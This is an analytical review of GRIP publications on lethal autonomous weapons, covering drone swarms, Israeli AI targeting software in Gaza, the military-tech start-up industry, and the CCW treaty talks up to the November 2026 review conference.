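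In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds simulated a flock of birds with three rules: avoid collisions, match the speed of your neighbours and stay close to them. Drones in a swarm can follow the same rules, so no central controller has to steer each one. A task-allocation algorithm then divides the work among them. In a Spanish system by the firm Escribano, software identified targets, ranked them and assigned drones to them, while the remaining drones replanned their mission.

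The operator of such a swarm gives orders to the group and cannot easily predict how each drone will carry them out. Researchers who study swarm control advise operators to wait before stepping in. If a swarm has partly broken up, several orders to regroup can scatter it further, so it may be better to let the algorithms settle first. Researchers call this "neglect benevolence". Watching many drones at once is also mentally demanding. Article 36, a British campaign group, asks whether such an operator can foresee enough to make the legal and ethical judgements that an attack requires.

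This argument is strong for large swarms that pick targets as they fly, but weaker for swarms in general, as Brabant's own examples show. Escribano's standard version keeps a person in control, with full autonomy as an option. In a Chinese promotional video an operator marks the target on a tablet, and in a British trial three operators ran 20 drones. Russia's planned Staya-93 was to be able to hit coordinates chosen in advance. The three flocking rules concern only flight. If a person has approved every target, an algorithm that assigns a drone to each may do little more than choose which weapon to use. These examples come from trials and advertising, though, and an operator with hundreds of drones might well approve targets in batches without looking closely at any of them.

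Brabant concludes that swarms should probably count as weapons of mass destruction. He relies on the analyst Zachary Kallenborn and on Agnès Callamard, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who wrote that swarms of thousands of drones have an "inherent" inability to tell soldiers from civilians. But even a small attack can fail to make this distinction, and the law already forbids such attacks. The UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction covers atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and future ones with comparable destructive effects. The Staya-93 would have had up to 100 drones, each with a 2.5 kg bomb, or 250 kg in all. A single conventional Iskander missile, which nobody counts as a weapon of mass destruction, carries about two to three times as much explosive.

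The label makes more sense as a warning about what swarms may become. A few people could in principle launch thousands of small weapons that each find and attack a person, and the death toll would no longer depend on how many soldiers could aim them. None of the swarms that Brabant lists had done anything like this.

Autonomy seems to have spread more slowly than he feared, since most kamikaze drones in Ukraine were still not choosing their own targets when Küntzler wrote in December 2025. But Wasinski (2025), in *L'imaginaire « start-up » de la guerre*, a GRIP report from May, describes a strong push for more autonomy. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had announced drones for Ukraine that would identify their own targets, and Ukraine had about two million hours of drone footage with which to train AI models. Electronic jamming adds to the demand for autonomy, because a drone that can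 finish its attack alone is still useful after losing its operator's signal.

### AI and the Israeli strikes on Gaza

During the war in Gaza, the debate turned to software that helps people decide what to bomb. *Ciblage algorithmique* (Ismailovic, 2025), which GRIP published in February as part of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, examines three Israeli systems.

- Habsora ("the Gospel") recommends buildings and other structures from which, according to the army, militants operate.
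- Lavender recommends people. It looks for signs of membership of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as frequent changes of phone number or contact with suspect numbers.
- Where's Daddy tracks people on the list and alerts officers when they go home, where their families may be with them.

The data come from intercepted calls, drones, satellites and cameras. Ismailovic traces the systems to Momentum, a 2020 plan to make the army faster and better connected, and to a book by Yossi Sariel, a former commander of intelligence Unit 8200. Sariel wanted machines to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. FMES's *Israël et le ciblage par l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), a French legal note, also puts AI at the centre of the Momentum reforms.

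According to her figures, Habsora could produce up to 100 targets a day, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The army's own checks found Lavender right about 90% of the time, which would leave some 3,700 people on the list by mistake. Officers often spent only 20 seconds on each approval. They could accept up to 20 civilian deaths for one Hamas fighter and more than 100 for a senior commander.

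Ismailovic compares 1,500 targets struck in "the first month" of the 2021 operation with 15,000 in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, but the 2021 fighting lasted eleven days, so the daily rate roughly tripled. At 100 targets a day, Habsora would have produced at most 3,500 in those 35 days, so most of the targets must have come from elsewhere or from older lists. The figure of 3,700 mistakes depends on the error rate in a sample holding for the whole list. Ismailovic accepts that the destruction might have been the same without AI.

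Most of the detail comes from two investigations by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine*, which relied on Israeli intelligence officers as sources. Ismailovic also cites Human Rights Watch, academic researchers and *The New York Times*, from which she takes the limits on civilian deaths. Several of her other sources lead back to *+972*, so they do not confirm its account independently. Newer claims also lead back to the magazine. *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) cites it for the report that unit 8200 was building a ChatGPT-like model to monitor Palestinians.

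Ismailovic gives Israel's side in one quotation, from a senior intelligence official who says the technology does great damage to the enemy and "minimal damage to non-combatants". She leaves out the army's reply to the Lavender story. In April 2024 the army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Readers need to know about this denial, though it is open to dispute, since a database that ranks people could do much of what the officers described.

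Outside experts also have doubts. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, Habsora is unlikely to be as sophisticated and autonomous as reports suggest. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that targeting procedures seem to differ between commanders and sectors, so what some officers told a journalist may not hold for the whole army. L'Homme and Perez (2026) are closer to Ismailovic on the claim of precision. They argue that armies have promised "surgical" violence since the Gulf War, and that this promise is an illusion that makes war look respectable.

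#### Why this software is not an autonomous weapon

Lavender and Habsora fall outside the Red Cross definition of autonomous weapons because they only recommend targets. An officer approves the targets, and other soldiers carry out the strike. Ismailovic says that the systems "do not kill alone". She therefore places responsibility with the people who chose to use them while knowing their limits.

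Ismailovic also argues that human approval of targets can become a formality. In a submission to the UN, the State of Palestine called this "nominal human input", as opposed to meaningful human control. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets in an hour. Checking them properly would remove the speed that makes the software attractive, and she sees this as a basic conflict in the idea of human control over such systems.

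The argument does not depend on every detail from *+972*. If officers approved people as targets in seconds, knowing that about one in ten was a mistake, then a human formally made the decision, but this did little to protect anyone. Outsiders cannot check how often this happened. A ban on autonomous weapons would not automatically cover such targeting software, because the weapon may be an ordinary bomb dropped by a pilot.

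### The "start-up" picture of war

Wasinski looks to money and institutions to explain why armies want AI so much despite these risks. In 1999 the CIA helped to found In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that put public money into technology start-ups. These included Keyhole, whose software became Google Earth, and Palantir, which now sells data-analysis software to armies. The "war on terror" brought more such firms into intelligence work, which led to work for the Pentagon.

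Venture capitalists invested more than $100 billion in American military technology firms between 2021 and 2023. Former officials took jobs in the industry, and executives took jobs in government. In March 2025, for example, President Trump nominated Michael Obadal of the weapons start-up Anduril as under secretary of the Army. Wasinski argues that the firms also promote a view of war in which bold entrepreneurs rescue the West from slow bureaucracies and every conflict has a technical solution. He fears that this view makes force more acceptable and draws attention away from diplomacy.

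Wasinski tests the industry's sales claims mainly against the war in Ukraine. Palantir's chief executive said in 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the targeting there, which Wasinski considers hard to verify. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that most small drones from American start-ups had performed poorly, and that users often preferred Chinese ones. AI had not given either side a decisive advantage. He concludes that the sector has grown more because of investors than because of what its equipment can do.

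The report is convincing on who profits and how officials and firms became so close, but less so on whether the technology works. A company can have selfish reasons to sell an effective weapon, and the failure of some American drones is little evidence of how well Ukrainian ones work. Few weapons would pass the test of deciding a war on their own. Wasinski also reports that venture-backed start-ups won less than 1% of the $411 billion in contracts that the Pentagon signed with private firms in 2023. This weakens his claim that the Pentagon had become a channel for their interests, although he expects their share to grow under Trump. He relies mainly on press articles and other secondary sources, and makes minor errors, such as dating the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to 2023.

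Papaemmanuel and Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), writing for the French institute Ifri, take the technology more seriously than Wasinski does. They also treat Anduril as a company trying to dominate a market, but they argue that military advantage now depends partly on collecting and combining data and on improving software quickly. Both views can be right, because useful technology can still attract exaggerated claims. The French army's Centre d'études stratégiques Terre warns against the myth of an all-powerful machine in *Démythifier l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2025), so Wasinski's scepticism about the marketing is shared beyond the peace movement. His explanation of why armies buy the products would need evidence from the armies' own trials and purchasing decisions.

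## GRIP and the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

On 13 November 2017, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) opened its first meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The same day, GRIP published a short text by Jacqmin (2017). *« Robots tueurs » : encadrement ou interdiction ?* set out the cases for regulating these weapons and for banning them, without choosing between the two. Four years later, Stan Brabant proposed what a treaty should contain, and by 2022 another GRIP researcher wanted states to negotiate it outside the CCW.

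### From an open question to a proposed treaty

Supporters of a ban feared that autonomous weapons would spread, including to terrorists. They also doubted that programmers could turn the laws of war into software, because telling a fighter from a civilian depends so much on context. It was unclear whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the commander would be held responsible if a machine broke the law.

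Supporters of regulation replied that terrorists ignore treaties, and that a ban would deprive armies of useful defences against missiles and mines. They preferred limits on use. An army could use the weapons only in the air, space or the deep sea, program them to attack only objects such as tanks, or let them act alone only when a person would be too slow. Supporters also wanted someone to be able to switch them off remotely at all times.

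Jacqmin thought the definition of "autonomous" mattered more than the choice between the two camps. NGOs worried that states would agree to a ban but define the term so narrowly that the ban covered no existing weapon. This fear was reasonable, since in 2021 France and Germany offered to renounce weapons that operate completely outside the human chain of command. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and a loitering munition that picks its own target after an officer launches it could remain legal.

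In December 2020, two months after GRIP joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Brabant published a text whose title asked when there would be a treaty to ban killer robots, so the ban itself was no longer the question. His November 2021 report ends with a proposal in three parts:

- a ban on "unpredictable" autonomous weapons, whose effects the user cannot adequately foresee;
- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people;
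- a duty to keep meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons.

Brabant's proposal closely follows the position that the Red Cross published in May 2021, and the campaign wanted much the same, so Brabant was adding GRIP's support to an existing plan. The proposal largely removes Jacqmin's dilemma because it bans some weapons and regulates the rest. For example, when Jacqmin wrote, two Belgian frigates carried Goalkeeper anti-missile guns, which have an autonomous mode. The navy could keep such guns under Brabant's treaty if the crew stayed in control of them. The treaty would make illegal the autonomous mode of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that can track and target people.

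Brabant treats human targets differently from missiles mainly for ethical reasons. He argues that a weapon that recognises a human target reduces a person to sensor data, and he agrees with the Red Cross that no algorithm should decide who lives or dies. The distinction is harder to draw in practice, since a weapon that attacks only tanks also kills their crews.

It is hard to tell how much joining the campaign changed GRIP's view, because Jacqmin and Brabant wrote separate papers, and both the weapons and the Red Cross's position had changed in the meantime.

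### Why some governments oppose a treaty

According to Brabant's summary of the written contributions to the 2021 talks, Australia called a treaty premature and Russia opposed any legally binding instrument. The United States argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the risk to civilians. It has since maintained that states should impose their own controls in line with existing law, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

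Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but it does not specify how much control a person must keep over the choice of target, which is the point in dispute. The American claim about civilians and many of the campaigners' warnings are difficult to test because, as the political scientist Charli Carpenter has argued, states would be banning most of these weapons before armies had used them widely, so both sides can speculate about the costs and benefits.

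Verification is a more serious problem for GRIP's proposal. The landmine treaty bans an object, so inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers destroy them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would often have to govern how soldiers use weapons that remain legal. The same hardware, as with Edge's QX munition, may work with or without an operator's approval. The campaign wants thorough training and strict limits on the duration, area and targets of each attack. A commander can follow such rules, but a foreign government could not easily check whether they were followed.

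### Belgium's position

Belgian politicians took up the issue before GRIP joined the campaign. In October 2016 two Green members of parliament, Wouter De Vriendt and Benoit Hellings, proposed a resolution asking the government to argue for a ban at the UN and to prohibit the production and use of fully autonomous weapons in Belgium. In July 2018 the Chamber of Representatives adopted a resolution in favour of an international ban.

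Belgium's ambassador, Marc Pecsteen, then chaired the GGE in 2021. The talks resumed online on 28 June after months of delay, which Brabant's diplomatic sources attributed to Russian pressure. Pecsteen asked governments for concrete written proposals. He chose not to speak for Belgium in the Geneva discussions, but the Belgian presidency told the broadcaster RTBF that the country wanted real regulation, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

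Brabant thought the talks had regained some momentum under Pecsteen. More and more governments supported combining bans with rules on human control, but Brabant still expected the CCW's review conference that December to fail, because a handful of states would block anything binding. The conference did fail, and only extended the GGE's work by a year.

Belgium has since become one of the treaty's main sponsors. In October 2026 it joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in formally proposing negotiations on a new CCW protocol, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Under their plan, an expert group would have met for 25 days in 2027 and produced a draft the same year. The proposal lists no weapons to ban, so it shows that Belgium wants binding rules soon but not which weapons it would prohibit.

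### What GRIP contributed

GRIP's documented role consists of its campaign membership, its letters to six arms makers and a series of publications. The publications describe the weapons and the talks for French-speaking readers, including politicians. They are commentary and should not count as political input, unlike evidence to a parliamentary committee, a statement at a CCW meeting or a submission to an EU body.

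The fact that GRIP and the Belgian government held similar views does not show that GRIP persuaded the government. De Vriendt and Hellings made their proposal a year before Jacqmin's text and four years before GRIP joined the campaign. The Red Cross, larger NGOs and other governments were also pressing for similar rules. GRIP may have helped to keep the subject under discussion in Belgium, but showing that it changed policy would require evidence from the officials or members of parliament who made the decisions.

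### Bannenberg's case for leaving the CCW

The failure of 2021 led GRIP to a more radical proposal about procedure. In *Encadrement des robots tueurs*, Bannenberg (2022) argued that there was little point in continuing to seek a treaty through the CCW, where the United States and Russia in particular had used the consensus rule as a veto. In July 2022 the GGE's Brazilian chair had proposed a report with both bans and regulations. Russia insisted on removing its substance, and the final version did not identify which weapons states should ban or how they should regulate the others.

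Bannenberg compared this record with two earlier campaigns. Supporters of a landmine ban left the CCW after its 1996 review conference did not agree to one, and supporters of a ban on cluster munitions left after the 2006 conference. Both groups had a treaty within two years. Campaigners on autonomous weapons had already stayed in the CCW through setbacks in 2016 and 2021. By June 2022, the campaign counted at least 70 states that wanted binding law.

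He thought states could instead negotiate through the UN General Assembly, as they had for the Arms Trade Treaty and the treaty banning nuclear weapons, or set up their own process, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions. Either way, a government or group of governments with enough diplomatic influence would have to take the lead, perhaps by calling a conference of states that already agreed on the aim.

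The comparison is useful, but Bannenberg slightly overstates it. The 2016 conference set up the GGE, so it was a setback only for those who had hoped for immediate negotiations. Landmines and cluster munitions had been killing civilians for decades when states banned them, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would be preventive. Carpenter, whom he cites, thinks this is partly why the campaign has taken longer. She adds that the pandemic kept campaigners from meeting diplomats, and that the many different arguments against the weapons made the campaign's aim less clear. She expected all three difficulties to ease.

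#### Would such a treaty influence states that stay out?

Bannenberg argues that a treaty made outside the CCW would affect even states that did not join it. He accepts that it would probably have fewer members, and the obvious objection is that the main producers of autonomous weapons would stay out. His first example is the United States, which had never joined the landmine treaty but decided in June 2022 to stop using antipersonnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, and to stop developing, producing and exporting them.

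Later events have weakened this example. The Obama administration had announced similar limits in 2014, the first Trump administration cancelled them in 2020, and the Biden administration's 2022 decision restored them. In November 2024, the Biden administration approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. Such a policy is much weaker than a legal obligation because a new president can drop it. The treaty may well have made mines less respectable in Washington, but other reasons must also have played a part, since American forces had hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War, six years before the treaty existed.

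In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to withdraw from the mine ban treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. The ban has not collapsed, because about 160 countries remain and most of them do not border Russia. But the withdrawals show that members may leave when they expect to fight a neighbour that is free to use the weapon. This risk could be greater for autonomous weapons if they give an army a large advantage.

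Bannenberg's second example is a statement of January 2022 in which the five permanent members of the Security Council said they wanted to work towards a world without nuclear weapons. None of the five belongs to the treaty banning those weapons. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had obliged them to pursue nuclear disarmament long before the ban treaty existed, so their statement is poor evidence that the newer treaty influenced them.

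Despite these two examples, a treaty may still affect states that have not joined it. Companies and banks may avoid a banned weapon even where it is legal, and allies may refuse to let it cross their territory. But Bannenberg's reply supports only the claim that a treaty can make a weapon harder for those states to use, without reliably stopping them.

### The talks from 2023 to 2026

States did not fully follow Bannenberg's advice. They kept the CCW talks going and opened a second discussion at the General Assembly. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States supported it. A second resolution, in December 2024, passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to consultations in New York in 2025. A later resolution won the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states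 support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These votes show wide concern, but they are not votes for a treaty.

In Geneva in 2023, the CCW's members gave the GGE the new task of drawing up "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair wrote a "rolling text", a draft that changed after each round of comments. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) follows its progress. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiations. Another 26 countries took this position in March 2026, and by September the total had reached 76. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, more than half of its 128 members.

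The figures that campaigners quote measure different things. All the figures in the table come from the campaign or from its monitoring project, Automated Decision Research.

| Date | What the states supported | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | A legally binding instrument | At least 70 |
| September 2026 | A legally binding instrument | 130 |
| September 2026 | Negotiations based on the GGE's text | 76 |
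| November 2026 | A legally binding instrument, halfway through the review conference | 98 |

The last figure, from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, does not mean that support had fallen since September. The 130 states cannot all belong to the CCW, which has only 128 members, several of them opposed. Group statements can also exaggerate support. In 2021 the Non-Aligned Movement called for a binding instrument on behalf of 120 states, but Bannenberg listed one of its members, India, among the states blocking an agreement.

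The GGE finished its work on 5 September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But during the final session, according to Løvold, American and Russian diplomats had weakened or deleted provisions that most others supported. The 76 states had declared support for earlier versions, so the agreed text was weaker than the one they had wanted as a basis for negotiations.

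### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what would follow. France and Germany, which had avoided calling for binding law in 2021, were by then among 50 states asking for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny. A majority at the conference supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year.

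*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, diplomats had bracketed all the operative parts of the text as disputed. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few people in the room seemed to understand. During the night the treaty's supporters settled for a plain "protocol", then for an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions". At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

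Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and much of this happened in private. His account of the result matches the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). States will spend two more years working out a possible agreement by consensus, and have not promised that it will be binding. *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the conference's chair, Julien Thöni, presented this as a decision to start drafting an international instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026.

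### Stay in the CCW or leave it?

The best reason to stay in the CCW is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it, and a protocol that they accepted would bind the armies most likely to use these weapons. The talks have also been more productive than Bannenberg expected. They produced an agreed definition and a text that 76 states were ready to negotiate on, and the number of countries in favour of binding law almost doubled in four years. Belgium and its six partners evidently still saw value in the forum, since they asked for a CCW protocol in October 2026. If they walked out now, they would give up a process due to finish in 2028, and Russia and the United States would be under less pressure to discuss the subject at all.

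But the conference went much as Bannenberg's account of the consensus rule would suggest. A majority made repeated concessions and still did not get a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The new process gives opponents at least two more chances to block a treaty, when states agree on the text and when they decide whether to make it a binding protocol. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

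States could keep negotiating in Geneva and, if the talks fail in 2028, take the CCW draft to the General Assembly in New York. They did this with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it that March, and within a week the General Assembly adopted the same text by a vote. The drawback of waiting is that armies are buying and using more autonomous weapons in the meantime. By October 2026 the press was reporting civilian deaths linked to such weapons in Ukraine, although the Associated Press noted a month later that armies had not yet deployed them widely.

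The value of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW would depend a good deal on whether France and Germany joined. Both have large arms industries, and both wanted a negotiating mandate within the CCW, where Russia and the United States would have had to accept the same rules. Neither has committed to a treaty that leaves those two countries out. A treaty without France and Germany would mostly bind states that produce few of these weapons, whereas their joining would bring in a substantial part of Europe's arms industry, even if Russia and the United States never signed.
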